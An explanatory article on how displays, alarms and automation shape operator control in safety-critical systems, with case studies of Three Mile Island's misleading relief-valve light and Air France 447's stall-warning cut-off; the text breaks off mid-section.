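# How interface design shapes operator control in safety-critical systems

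## How displays and alarms steer the people who run hazardous systems

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include reactors, refineries, airliners, ships and hospital equipment. Operators are the people who supervise these systems and can act on them, including pilots, air traffic controllers, helmsmen, drivers, clinicians and the board operators who sit at the consoles in a plant's control room. Most operators cannot see the process they are responsible for. Reactor operators cannot look into the core, and a controller handling aircraft at night works from symbols on a screen. Operators learn the state of the system and act on it through an interface, which consists of displays, sounds, controls and menus.

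The design of an interface partly determines what happens to the process it controls. A designer chooses which quantities appear, how loudly a warning sounds and which buttons are within reach, often years before the emergency in which those choices matter. Human factors, the discipline that studies how people and equipment fit together, has studied these choices since the Second World War. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes how the field began with displays and controls, moved on to the whole loop of person and machine, and then had to deal with computers that run the process while a person oversees them.

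### The control loop

Take a storage tank filling with fuel.

1. Process: fuel flows in and the level rises.
2. Sensor: a gauge turns the level into an electrical signal.
3. Logic: software converts the signal into a percentage and compares it with a limit, say 90%.
4. Display: a screen shows the percentage, and above the limit a horn sounds.
5. Operator: the board operator reads the number, compares it with what she expected and decides what to do.
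6. Control: she clicks a button that commands the inlet valve to close.
7. Process again: the valve moves, the flow stops, and the gauge picks up the new level.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to finding hazards in complex systems, reduces control to a loop in which a controller, either a person or a machine, sends control actions to a process and gets feedback on their effect. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) adds that the controller forms beliefs about the process from feedback and other information, and chooses actions based on those beliefs. This step matters most for interfaces because an operator who reasons well can still overfill a tank if the screen shows the wrong level.

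Missing feedback can also cause damage. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the rudder pedals of a flight simulator, although the same parts hold up in real aircraft. The simulator's software left out the small nose-down movement that pilots feel when an aircraft comes to a stop. Without that cue, they braked longer and harder than necessary. Leveson and Thomas recommend restoring the cue. An analyst who looked only at the broken part would have ordered stronger pedals or retrained the pilots.

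### Supervisory control and what it leaves to people

In most modern plants and vehicles, a computer runs its own control loop inside the operator's. The tank operator might set a target of 85% and let the computer open and close the valve. Sheridan and Hennessy call this supervisory control. In their strict definition, the person sets starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information from a computer that itself senses the process and acts on it. Their broader definition also includes a computer that only condenses raw data into a display or expands a simple command into detailed actions. In both cases, the operator sees and acts only through the computer, and may not know which arrangement is in use.

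The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, learns from the result, and then starts again. On a quiet day, nearly all of this work is monitoring. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why monitoring is a bad job to give a person.

Bainbridge argues that designers regard people as unreliable and automate every task they can specify. Operators are left with the tasks designers could not work out how to automate, usually those that arise in abnormal conditions. These are the hardest tasks, and operators no longer get practice from the easy ones. Bainbridge cites studies of operators moving a process from one steady level to another. Experienced operators make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to the new level, while inexperienced operators make it oscillate around the target. Physical skills decay without use,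 so an experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may perform like a beginner. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong and the task requires more skill than usual.

Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Monitoring therefore requires an automatic alarm, but it is then unclear who will notice if the alarm stops working. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for the drift until it becomes too large to correct. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention,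 may need the largest investment in operator training. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that would be clearly impractical.

The paper is a five-page argument based on other people's studies and some plant experience, and it does not show that automation makes systems more dangerous overall. Some of its evidence favors automation. In one set of experiments, people did better by hand on a single control loop but better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Most researchers would accept the trade-off described in a lecture published by NASA, that a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails.

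### Five places where the interface can change the outcome

A control point is a feature of the interface whose design affects the process, whether or not anyone meant it as a control. For example, the colour of a number can be a control point. Control points are also called "control surfaces", a term unrelated here to the flaps and rudder of an aircraft. Control points occur at five places in the loop.

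The earliest design choice that affects operators is what the system measures. If a tank has a level gauge but no temperature sensor, the operator gets no sign of overheating, however good the screen is.

Sheridan and Hennessy recommend that a display show all the information a particular decision needs, and no more, in the most understandable form. This is hard because designers mostly have normal operation in mind. Bainbridge warns that a display ideal for normal conditions can hide the start of abnormal ones, and advises against making operators switch between screens for information they need for a single decision.

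Salience, or how strongly a signal stands out from its surroundings, determines what an operator notices in time. A red light that is conspicuous on a dark panel is easy to miss among forty others.

The interface also makes some actions easier to take than others. If "close inlet" is a single button while "divert to second tank" is three menus down, operators in a hurry will tend to close the inlet. An on-screen recommendation influences their choice more openly.

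Finally, a system's design determines what happens if nobody acts. Sheridan and Hennessy give the example of a lift whose doors close automatically unless the attendant sees a late passenger and presses "door open". For industrial processes, Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advises against building the process.

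Safety engineers rank protective measures in a "hierarchy of controls", with the most effective at the top. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, place alarms and operator displays among the engineering controls, above procedures and training but below removing the hazard or substituting another approach. A tank that physically cannot overflow needs no high-level alarm, so an accident that seems to have been caused by a bad alarm also raises the question of why the alarm was the last safeguard.

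### Situation awareness and mode

Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) presents the standard model, which has three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. An operator filling a tank perceives that the gauge reads 88%, comprehends that this is high with an hour of the delivery left, and projects that the tank will overflow in twenty minutes. An interface may support one level but not the next. A bare number supports perception, while a trend line with the limit drawn on it also makes projection much easier.

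Endsley names attention and working memory as critical limits on how much operators can take in. Time is also a critical limit. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to take over suddenly has no such time to prepare. Johnsen and Park note that people in a crisis can need ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly. The term "situation awareness" calls for some caution, because an investigator who writes that a crew "lost situation awareness" has described a gap between what the crew believed and what was true, but has not explained it.

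One common source of that gap is mode, a system setting that changes what a control or display means. In September 2008 a tyre exploded on a Learjet 60 in South Carolina and damaged sensors in the landing gear. According to *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2020), the computer then classed the aircraft as airborne, so when the pilots commanded reverse thrust to slow down, it increased thrust instead. Leveson and Thomas describe a related accident in Moscow in 2012. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the weight-on-wheels switches did not activate, so the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots, who expected them to deploy as usual, applied high engine power, and the aircraft accelerated until it hit a highway embankment. In both cases a familiar command had a different effect because of a condition inside the software. Thomas cautions that many factors contributed to the Learjet crash, and how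 clearly either cockpit showed the change is a separate question.

### Automation bias

Automated output is anything a machine computes and presents to an operator, such as a reading, alarm, score or recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to follow this output, or to take its absence as a sign of safety, instead of checking other evidence. It can lead to errors of omission, in which the operator does not act because no alert appears. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) points out that the machine may be silent only because it cannot detect the problem. Automation bias can also lead to errors of commission, in which the operator follows wrong advice although better evidence is available.

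Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong recommendations. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid stayed silent on six events out of a hundred, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, against 0.18 for students working without it. On six other events the aid recommended something wrong, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. Students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of a hundred against 83.68 for those without it.

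The joystick task, which ran without pause, is a likelier cause of this than blind faith in machines. The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, find that complacency about automation arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) similarly object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a fault of attitude, which leads managers to prescribe training or new procedures that do not address all the causes.

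### Why operators discount alarms

An alarm, usually called an alert in aviation and medicine, signals that a condition needs the operator's attention or action. How much an operator should trust an alarm depends on its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that signal a real problem. Three proportions determine that share: how many situations are dangerous (p), how many dangerous situations trigger the alarm (d), and how many harmless situations trigger it (f).

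Positive predictive value = (d × p) ÷ [(d × p) + f × (1 − p)]

Suppose that 1 situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and that an alarm system detects 99% of dangers and gives a false alert in 1% of harmless situations. Out of 100,000 situations, 100 are dangerous, and 99 of those set off an alert. The other 99,900 are harmless, but 999 of them also set off an alert. Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts, or about 9%, are therefore real. Halving the false alarm rate would raise that share to about 17%, whereas detecting every danger would leave it at about 9%.

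| System, per 100,000 situations | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Detection raised to 100% | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.1% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Danger ten times rarer | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

The last row shows that if engineers make a plant safer without changing its alarms, a larger share of those alarms will be false.

An operator on the first system meets ten false alerts for every real one. Suppose she can only respond in full or carry on. Responding in full to every alert is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents is more than about eleven times as great as the burden of responding. That may well not be true of a minor fault, and each response also takes attention from other work. So she can reasonably learn from experience that an alert is probably false, and check before acting. Ignoring alerts altogether is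 harder to defend when the danger is grave, since even this unreliable alert raises the chance of danger ninetyfold, from 0.1% to 9%. A quick check is a sensible middle course if the interface allows one and she can finish it before the next alert arrives. Engineers commonly call more than ten alarms in ten minutes an alarm flood, because one operator can no longer handle each of them.

In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, the neglect of automation that could help. They trace many false alarms to designers who set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the danger is. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed dangers, and the rarer the danger, the more false alarms a designer must accept to keep misses low. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) cites a finding by Sorkin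 and Woods that a person with an alarm may outperform a person without one only while the false-alarm rate stays fairly low. Nuisance alerts, which meet their technical trigger but call for no action, interrupt operators just as false alarms do and also teach them to disregard the alarm.

### What an accident can prove about an interface

After an accident, investigators can often establish what the display showed and what the operator did. But to conclude that the display caused the outcome, they need to know what the same operator would have done with a different display, which they cannot observe. Knowing the outcome also makes the missed cue look more obvious to them than it was, and shifts on which an identical display worked well produce no accident reports. One accident is therefore weaker evidence about cause than a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who gets which interface.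 Random assignment evens out training, fatigue and talent between the groups, so a large difference in results points to the design.

Experiments let researchers control conditions, but they are less realistic than actual operations. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) noted that researchers cannot properly control conditions in a working plant, that large simulators are expensive, and that small laboratory tasks may leave out the conditions that matter. The last problem persists. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people can tell good AI advice from bad, and 20 of them used novices. Studies of novices can show that a design changes behaviour, but not how much it would change an experienced pilot's. Accident reports involve real operators, workloads and consequences. They are stronger evidence against an interface when other crews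 have made the same mistake with the same display, or when investigators reproduce the mistake in a simulator.

Johnsen and Park urge investigators to look beyond "human error" and ask how the people involved understood their situation. Blaming a bad interface can also lead investigators to miss other causes, such as a short-handed or untrained crew or the lack of an automatic shutoff valve.

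## Three Mile Island: a light that showed the command, not the valve

On 28 March 1979 the core of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, partly melted after its operators cut back the emergency cooling water. They had wrongly concluded from a light going out that a valve was closed, and from a high gauge reading that the core was under water. Little radioactivity escaped. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average dose to the two million people in the area at about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. The commission attributes the accident to equipment failures, design problems and workers' errors. It is hard to settle how much the control panel was to blame, because the operators had also learned a rule that required them to cut back the water.

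### The cooling loop and its relief valve

In a reactor of this type, pumps drive water round a closed circuit, the primary loop. The water carries heat from the core to the steam generators, where the heat boils water in a separate circuit. The steam from that second circuit turns the turbine. The primary water is at roughly 300 °C and stays liquid only because it is under about 150 times atmospheric pressure, so it boils if the pressure falls far enough.

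The pressurizer is a tall tank connected to the primary loop. Its lower part holds water and its upper part holds a cushion of steam, which absorbs changes in pressure. In normal operation the rest of the loop contains no steam, so the water level in the pressurizer is a good measure of whether the loop is full. Operators at Three Mile Island had no direct measure, because the vessel around the core was always full in normal operation and so had no water-level instrument.

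A relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opens when the pressure gets too high, lets steam out into a drain tank, and should close once the pressure drops. If it sticks open and operators know it, they can easily stop the flow by closing a second valve in the same pipe, called the block valve.

### Two hours and twenty-two minutes

President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident. The times below follow its 1979 report.

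| Time from the start | In the plant | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The main feedwater pumps stop, so the steam generators no longer remove enough heat | Alarms begin |
| 3 to 8 seconds | Pressure rises, the relief valve opens and the reactor shuts down automatically | The relief valve's light comes on |
| 13 seconds | Pressure has dropped, but the valve sticks open | The light goes out |
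| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps start injecting about 1,000 gallons a minute | The pressurizer level is rising |
| 4½ minutes | Injection drops below 100 gallons a minute | Operators stop one pump and throttle the other |
| 15 minutes | The drain tank overfills and its safety disc bursts | The tank's gauges are behind the main panel |
| 1¼ to 1¾ hours | Steam in the loop makes the main coolant pumps vibrate | Operators turn those pumps off |
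| 2 hours 22 minutes | The leak stops | Operators close the block valve |

A shut-down reactor still needs cooling because radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat. With the main pumps off and little water coming in, the water level in the vessel dropped and the core overheated.

An electrically operated pilot opened the relief valve. The light on the panel came on when the control system sent the signal to open the valve and went out when that signal stopped. Engineers would call this command feedback. A sensor on the valve would have given state feedback, which comes from the equipment itself.

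A light that shows only the command sent to a valve goes out whether the valve closes properly or jams, so an operator cannot use it to tell which has happened. It may be worse than no light, since an operator without one would have a reason to look for other evidence.

A relief valve had already stuck open at the same reactor on 29 March 1978, after a fuse blew, according to an NRC catalogue of events that could have led to core damage. The Kemeny Commission found that the plant added the light after that incident. Its owners had correctly seen that operators needed to know about the valve, but the light showed the command sent to the valve rather than its actual position.

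### Why the level rose while the reactor lost water

Steam was leaking from the top of the pressurizer. As it escaped, the pressure fell throughout the loop until the hottest water began to boil. Steam takes up much more room than water, so the bubbles pushed water out of the loop and up into the pressurizer, and the level gauge rose. If the leak had been in a pipe full of water, pressure and level would at first have fallen together, and the gauge would have been a fair guide to how much water the loop held.

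The same thing had already happened at a reactor at Beznau in Switzerland on 20 August 1974, when one of its two relief valves broke and stayed open. Engineers from Westinghouse, an American reactor manufacturer, reconstructed the event from the plant's recorders. Pressure fell from a peak of 160 bar to 70 bar, at which water boils at about 285 °C, roughly the temperature of the coolant. The pressurizer level had sunk to 23%, but it then climbed past 100% and stayed off the scale for three to five minutes. When an operator closed the block valve, the leak stopped, but the steam bubbles collapsed and the level fell to 5%.

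The false level also delayed the automatic safety system at Beznau, and the fault lay in the choice of measurement. Emergency injection there required both low pressure and low pressurizer level. Pressure was low within minutes, but injection did not start until the level collapsed, about eleven minutes after the reactor shut down.

American operators did not get the Beznau account until after their own accident. In a July 1979 memo, *Additional Precursor Event*, Lanning (1979) told NRC colleagues that the Beznau event could have given some insight into how the pressurizer level behaved, and suggested finding out whether Westinghouse had ever reported it to the NRC or its customers. That September, Ross (1979) sent the engineers' report to every American power reactor licensee in *Transmittal of Reports Regarding Foreign Reactor Operating Experiences*. The report recommended separate alarms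 to show for certain that each relief valve had opened. But the engineers proposed to trigger those alarms from the pressure signals that control the valves, even though they had just examined a valve that did not respond to its signal. Like the light at Three Mile Island, the alarms would have shown the command rather than the valve's actual position.

### The evidence that operators missed

Other instruments in the control room showed evidence of the leak. Steam from the relief valve was heating and filling the drain tank, but the gauges for the tank's pressure and temperature were on the back of the panels, where operators at the main console could not see them. The temperature in the valve's discharge pipe was also high, but operators discounted that reading because they thought a leaking valve had been keeping it high since before the accident.

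The operators also faced more than 100 alarms in the first few minutes, by the Kemeny Commission's count, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind, so for part of the morning its output was badly out of date. One operator failed to notice that two valves in the backup feedwater lines were closed. Each had a warning light, but a maintenance tag was hanging over one of the lights. The crew found the closed valves after eight minutes. The commission did not think the delay had much effect on the outcome, but the problem took up attention that the operators needed for the relief valve.

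These details suggest that the bad light was not the only cause of the accident. An operator who doubted the light could have walked round the panel and checked the tank. But the operators saw nothing in the light to make them doubt it, and they were also facing a hundred other signals.

### The case for blaming the training

The Kemeny Commission concluded that inappropriate operator action was the main reason a minor failure became a serious accident. It attributed that action partly to poor training, unclear procedures, the control room's design and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan says he thinks this is still unfair to the operators. He was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor also made by Babcock & Wilcox, when nearly the same accident happened there eighteen months before Three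 Mile Island.

On 24 September 1977 the relief valve at Davis-Besse opened and failed to close. The NRC catalogue attributes this to a relay missing from the valve's control circuit. Pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes, according to an NRC record. The pressurizer level rose, and the crew turned off emergency injection. Derivan counts five licensed operators who took part in that decision or went along with it. After about twenty minutes Derivan realised what was happening, and the crew stopped the leak. They also had more room for error than the crew at Three Mile Island, because Davis-Besse had been running at only 9% of full power and its core had much less heat to remove.

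According to Derivan, Babcock & Wilcox taught operators never to let emergency injection fill the pressurizer completely, or "pump you solid", because the loop would then have no steam cushion. Operators who broke this rule in the simulator failed their certification exam. The rule made sense for a leak in a pipe full of water, but the company had not understood that a leak from the steam space would send water level and pressure in opposite directions. Neither the simulator training nor the procedures prepared operators for this, and those who followed the rule shut off water that the core needed.

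Internal memos support him. On 1 November 1977 a Babcock & Wilcox engineer named Kelly raised the Davis-Besse crew's decision with colleagues and suggested guidelines on when to stop injection. Walters, one of those colleagues, answered nine days later that the operators had responded correctly given their training. He and the training department both assumed that pressure and level would move in the same direction during a leak. Derivan read this exchange as proof that the company had examined the problem without recognizing it, and the operators at Three Mile Island never heard about Davis-Besse.

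Derivan has an obvious interest in clearing operators who did what he did, and his suspicion that investigators deliberately left out the manufacturer's mistake is speculation. He also goes too far in saying that Westinghouse did not understand leaks of this kind, since its engineers had correctly explained the rising level at Beznau in 1974. Still, his account of the rule is hard to dismiss. Two crews made the same mistake with similar instruments, but they had also had the same training, so we cannot tell from the repetition whether the instruments or the training caused it.

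An event at Crystal River in Florida, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, comes closer to separating them. On 26 February 1980, eleven months after Three Mile Island, a short circuit cut the power to many of the plant's instruments and made the relief valve open and stay open. Emergency injection started. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 80-10*, about 70% of the readings in the affected system were missing or wrong, and the operator decided that he did not have enough information to justify stopping the pumps. The pumps filled the pressurizer, and about 43,000 gallons of water spilled into the containment building. Leaving them on was expensive, but it was the right decision. The operator had much worse information than the operators at Three Mile Island, but he did better because he kept the water on when in doubt.

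The comparison favours Derivan, but the operator at Crystal River had good reason to know that his instruments had failed. The instruments at Three Mile Island appeared to work and gave consistent readings, which made it much harder for the crew to decide that they did not know enough.

Beznau, by contrast, may be evidence that a better indicator helps. Its operator closed the block valve two or three minutes after the shutdown. A reader's comment on a blog by Devanney attributes this to a mechanical indicator in the control room that showed the valve's position. If the comment is right, Beznau comes close to the missing test of the indicator's effect, because it had the same fault and the same false level reading as Three Mile Island but a better indicator. But the Westinghouse engineers did not record how the operator found the fault, and a blog comment is weak evidence. Different training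 may explain his response instead.

Training best explains why the crew at Three Mile Island cut the water, and the interface best explains why they took more than two hours to find the leak. Correcting either one would probably have saved the core. If the crew had known the valve was open, they could have closed the block valve within minutes, and the misleading level reading would have mattered little. If they had left the emergency pumps running, the core would have stayed covered even with the valve open, as Derivan himself accepts.

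### What the NRC changed

In 1980 the NRC gathered its new requirements in NUREG-0737. According to the NRC's *Issue 70 PORV and Block Valve Reliability*, plants had to show that relief valves and block valves worked under all the flows expected in operation and in accidents, and that a block valve could shut off a stuck relief valve. The NRC also required direct indication of valve position, either from a detector on the valve or from a reliable sign of flow in its discharge pipe.

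After the Pilgrim reactor in Massachusetts shut down in February 2013, operators tried three times to open a relief valve to lower the pressure. Each time, the acoustic monitor in the pipe beyond the valve did not respond as they expected, so they used two other valves. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *When Safety Relief Valves Fail to Provide Safety or Relief* lists the episode among valve failures. A light like the one at Three Mile Island, which showed the command, not the valve's position, would presumably have come on at all three attempts.

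Another requirement was a safety parameter display, which shows the most important readings in an emergency together, including those for core cooling and the containment building. Operators then don't have to work out the plant's overall condition from hundreds of separate gauges and lights.

Emergency procedures changed as well. The old ones were written for particular accidents, so operators had to diagnose the accident before they could find the right instructions, and a crew that misdiagnosed it would follow the wrong ones. The new, symptom-based procedures tell operators how to respond to instrument readings. If the coolant is too close to its boiling point at the current pressure, operators keep injecting water, whatever they think the cause is. At Three Mile Island, comparing temperature with pressure would have shown operators that the coolant was boiling, which they could not tell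 from the pressurizer level.

The NRC believes the reforms as a whole significantly improved reactor safety, though it is judging its own work. Training, staffing, equipment and displays all changed over the same period, so its assessment does not show how much the displays contributed.

NRC staff now review control room designs against NUREG-0700, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*. The NRC published the current edition, Revision 4 (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026 to succeed the version by O'Hara and Fleger (2020). Its fifteen sections cover topics such as alarms, safety parameter displays, on-screen controls and computer-based procedures, and one deals with the effects of degraded instruments or displays. The guide covers human factors but not the design of instrumentation and control systems. The light at Three Mile Island involved both, because a human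 factors reviewer can object that a light is misleading, but an instrumentation engineer has to put a sensor on the valve.

### Controls on a screen

In older control rooms, each switch and gauge had a fixed place on a wall or console. In newer ones, operators do much of their work through "soft controls", which are buttons and other controls drawn on a screen. Software can group related readings and show the drain tank's pressure on the operators' main screens instead of on a back panel. But a screen shows only part of the plant at a time, so operators must find the right page, find the right item on it, and move a cursor there.

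Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ATIM*, modelled how long the second and third of these steps take. Students and experienced operators read written procedures and checked the corresponding values on a simulated nuclear control screen. The researchers kept 548 successful trials and fitted this equation to the times:

Time = K₁ × N × (1 + S) + a + b × log₂(D/50 + 1) + K₂ × S + c × N × S

N is the number of items on the screen, S is the share of item pairs with similar names, and D is the distance the cursor travels in pixels. The other letters are constants, which the researchers estimated separately for students and operators and for three kinds of task. Putting the average features of each kind of task into the equation for operators gives these times:

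| Kind of task | Items on screen | Pairs with similar names | Cursor travel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few items, distinct names | about 4 | 0.3% | 489 pixels | 5.5 s |
| Few items, similar names | about 5 | 94% | 636 pixels | 5.7 s |
| Many items, long cursor travel | about 13 | 22% | 795 pixels | 11.9 s |

Crowded screens with long cursor movements roughly double the time. Similar names seem to add almost no time, but the researchers kept only successful trials. If similar names make people pick the wrong item, those errors would be missing from the data.

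The equation predicts times better than it explains them. In the slowest kind of task, the cursor term accounts for more than ten of the twelve seconds, which is far longer than it takes to move a mouse across a screen. The term probably includes time that people spent searching or rereading the procedure. On trials the researchers had held back for testing, predictions for individual steps were off by an average of 3.17 seconds. Some errors were much larger, such as a step that took operators 25.5 seconds against a prediction of 17.5.

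Xiao and colleagues want such estimates for reliability analysis, in which engineers compare the time an action takes with the time available. At twelve seconds each, ten checks take two minutes. The operator at Beznau closed the block valve in two or three minutes, and the crew at Three Mile Island cut the water after four and a half minutes, so a two-minute delay could matter. The actual delay would be longer, because the equation has no term for switching between screens.

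The larger problem with navigation, beyond the time it takes, is that operators need a reason to look for a page. An operator who knows that the drain tank matters can open its page in a few seconds, but one who does not suspect a leak has no reason to open it, and the reading is as well hidden as it was on the back of the panel in 1979. The new section in O'Hara and colleagues' guide covers how a control room's displays and controls work together, including large displays that the whole crew can see. Such displays keep chosen readings in view without anyone having to open a page. Computer-based procedures or an AI assistant might also bring up the right page when it is needed, but only if their designers had foreseen which page that would be.

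## Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX: silent and competing cockpit warnings

Three airliners crashed between 2009 and 2019, killing 574 people, after false sensor readings set off alerts that did not enable the pilots to diagnose the problem in time. On Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. On two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a false stall warning shook the captain's control column while an automatic system pushed the nose down, and no alert identified that system.

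A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, exceeds a critical value. The air then no longer flows smoothly over the wing, lift drops, and the aircraft sinks even with its nose pointing up. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, which reduces the angle of attack.

### Flight 447: from iced probes to a stall

Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Shortly after 2:00 UTC the captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls at 35,000 feet in light turbulence. The *Final Report* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigator, uses data from the flight recorders, recovered from the seabed two years later, to reconstruct what followed.

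Airliners measure speed with pitot probes, tubes that face into the oncoming air. A computer calculates the speed from the difference between the pressure in the tube and the pressure of the surrounding air. The A330 has three heated probes, each supplying a separate system, but this gives little protection against ice crystals in high-altitude cloud, which can block all three probes at once. The crystals can enter a probe faster than the heater can melt them, and the indicated speed then drops, usually for a minute or two. The BEA gives the example of an A330 cruising at 272 knots whose displayed speed would fall to 97.

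At 2:10:05 the measured speeds no longer agreed and the autopilot disconnected. The flight control computers also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law, the software keeps the angle of attack below the stall even if a pilot holds the sidestick fully back. Alternate law removes that protection, so the same movement can stall the aircraft.

| Time (UTC) | Aircraft and pilots | Stall warning | Flight director bars |
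|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects; the pilot flying pulls the nose up | Two short bursts within eight seconds | Vanish at 2:10:08 |
| 2:10:26 | Climbing fast towards 37,000 feet | Silent | Back for ten seconds, showing a climb of 6,000 feet a minute |
| 2:10:51 | Maximum thrust and more nose-up inputs | Starts to sound continuously | Back since 2:10:47, showing a climb of 1,400 feet a minute |
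| About 2:11:45 | The captain has returned; falling at 10,000 feet a minute through about 35,000 feet | Stops after 54 seconds | Gone since 2:11:40 |
| About 2:12:17 | Nose-down inputs | Returns soon afterwards | Absent |
| 2:12:52 | Nose-up input | Returns | Back for six seconds, showing a climb of 1,400 feet a minute |
| 2:13:52 | Nose-up input | Returns | Back for about a second, at 2:13:57 |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea | | |

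The crew of Air France 447 had to do very little to keep the aircraft flying safely. In the BEA's simulation of the first minute after the autopilot disconnected, an aircraft with no pilot input rolled gradually but hardly changed its pitch or height. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and all three displayed speeds agreed again about a minute after the disconnection. By then the pilot flying had climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, and the aircraft had lost speed and stalled.

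### How lowering the nose brought the warning back

The A330's stall warning is a synthetic voice repeating "STALL", followed by a chirping sound. It depends on sensors that measure the angle of attack, which need enough moving air to give a reliable reading. The designers added a cut-off to prevent false warnings. If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle of attack as invalid and the warning cannot sound.

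A deeply stalled aircraft can meet the same condition while moving quite fast. Flight 447 was falling with its nose up, so the air came mostly from below and little of it entered the forward-facing probes. At the last recorded moment it was moving forward at 107 knots and down at about 108, so its speed along its path was roughly 150 knots. The stall caused the low speed reading, which led the software to discard the evidence of the stall.

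The warning then worked like this:

1. The angle of attack exceeds 40 degrees, all three measured speeds drop below 60 knots, and the warning stops.
2. The pilot pushes the stick forward, and the angle begins to fall.
3. Air enters the probes more directly, a measured speed rises above 60 knots, and the computers accept an angle reading again.
4. The accepted reading is still at least 35 degrees, far above the warning threshold, so the warning sounds.
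5. If the pilot now pulls back, the angle rises, the measured speeds drop, and the warning stops again.

A pilot who judged his actions by the stall warning would conclude that lowering the nose was causing the stall and raising it was ending it. The warning restarted ten times after 2:11:45, and the BEA found that the pilot flying responded at least twice by pulling the nose up.

The cut-off may not have been the only reason he did so. The investigators' timings show that the flight director bars, which guide a pilot's steering, also reappeared on both occasions, because they too needed valid speeds. The first time, they indicated a climb. He may have been responding to the warning, following the bars, or both.

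Whether the warning's cut-off contributed to the deaths depends on whether anyone could still have saved the aircraft. The BEA thought it was "doubtless already too late" when the captain came back, and that only an exceptionally determined crew with a good understanding of the situation might have recovered. The French appeal court, which ruled on the accident in 2026, relied on experts who considered the aircraft still recoverable at 35,000 feet, about where it was when the warning first stopped. If those experts are right, the warning became misleading while the aircraft could still be saved, just as the captain, who had nearly 11,000 flying hours, returned and tried to work out what was happening. The BEA thought the repeated stops and starts made his analysis harder.

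Iced probes had already shortened the stall warning once, in a different way. The warning's angle-of-attack threshold depends on the measured Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound), because a wing stalls at a smaller angle when flying fast. Soon after the autopilot disconnected, falsely low Mach readings raised the threshold to about 10 degrees, so a warning that should have lasted several seconds sounded only in two short bursts.

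With any cut-off of this kind, silence can mean either that there is no stall or that the computer cannot determine whether there is one. Designers can distinguish the two by displaying a message that the warning is unavailable, or by keeping an active warning on until a valid reading shows that the danger has passed. The second method would have kept the warning on during flight 447's fall, but it would also prolong a false alarm from a broken sensor. The BEA recommended that the European regulator, EASA, review how stall warnings work when measured speeds are very low. In a pilots' forum discussion of that recommendation (Owain Glyndwr and DozyWannabe, 2012), one contributor cited a European certification rule that requires a stall warning, once started, to continue until the angle of attack returns to about where the warning began. He took this to rule out any cut-off based on speed.

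### Bars that vanished and came back with a different instruction

The flight director draws two green bars in the centre of each pilot's main display, one for pitch and one for roll. A pilot who keeps them centred follows the path the computer has calculated. The computer needs at least two valid speed sources to calculate that path. When fewer than two are valid, the bars disappear but the flight director stays switched on, and the bars come back about a second after the sources recover. The autopilot and automatic thrust, by contrast, stay off until a pilot presses a button.

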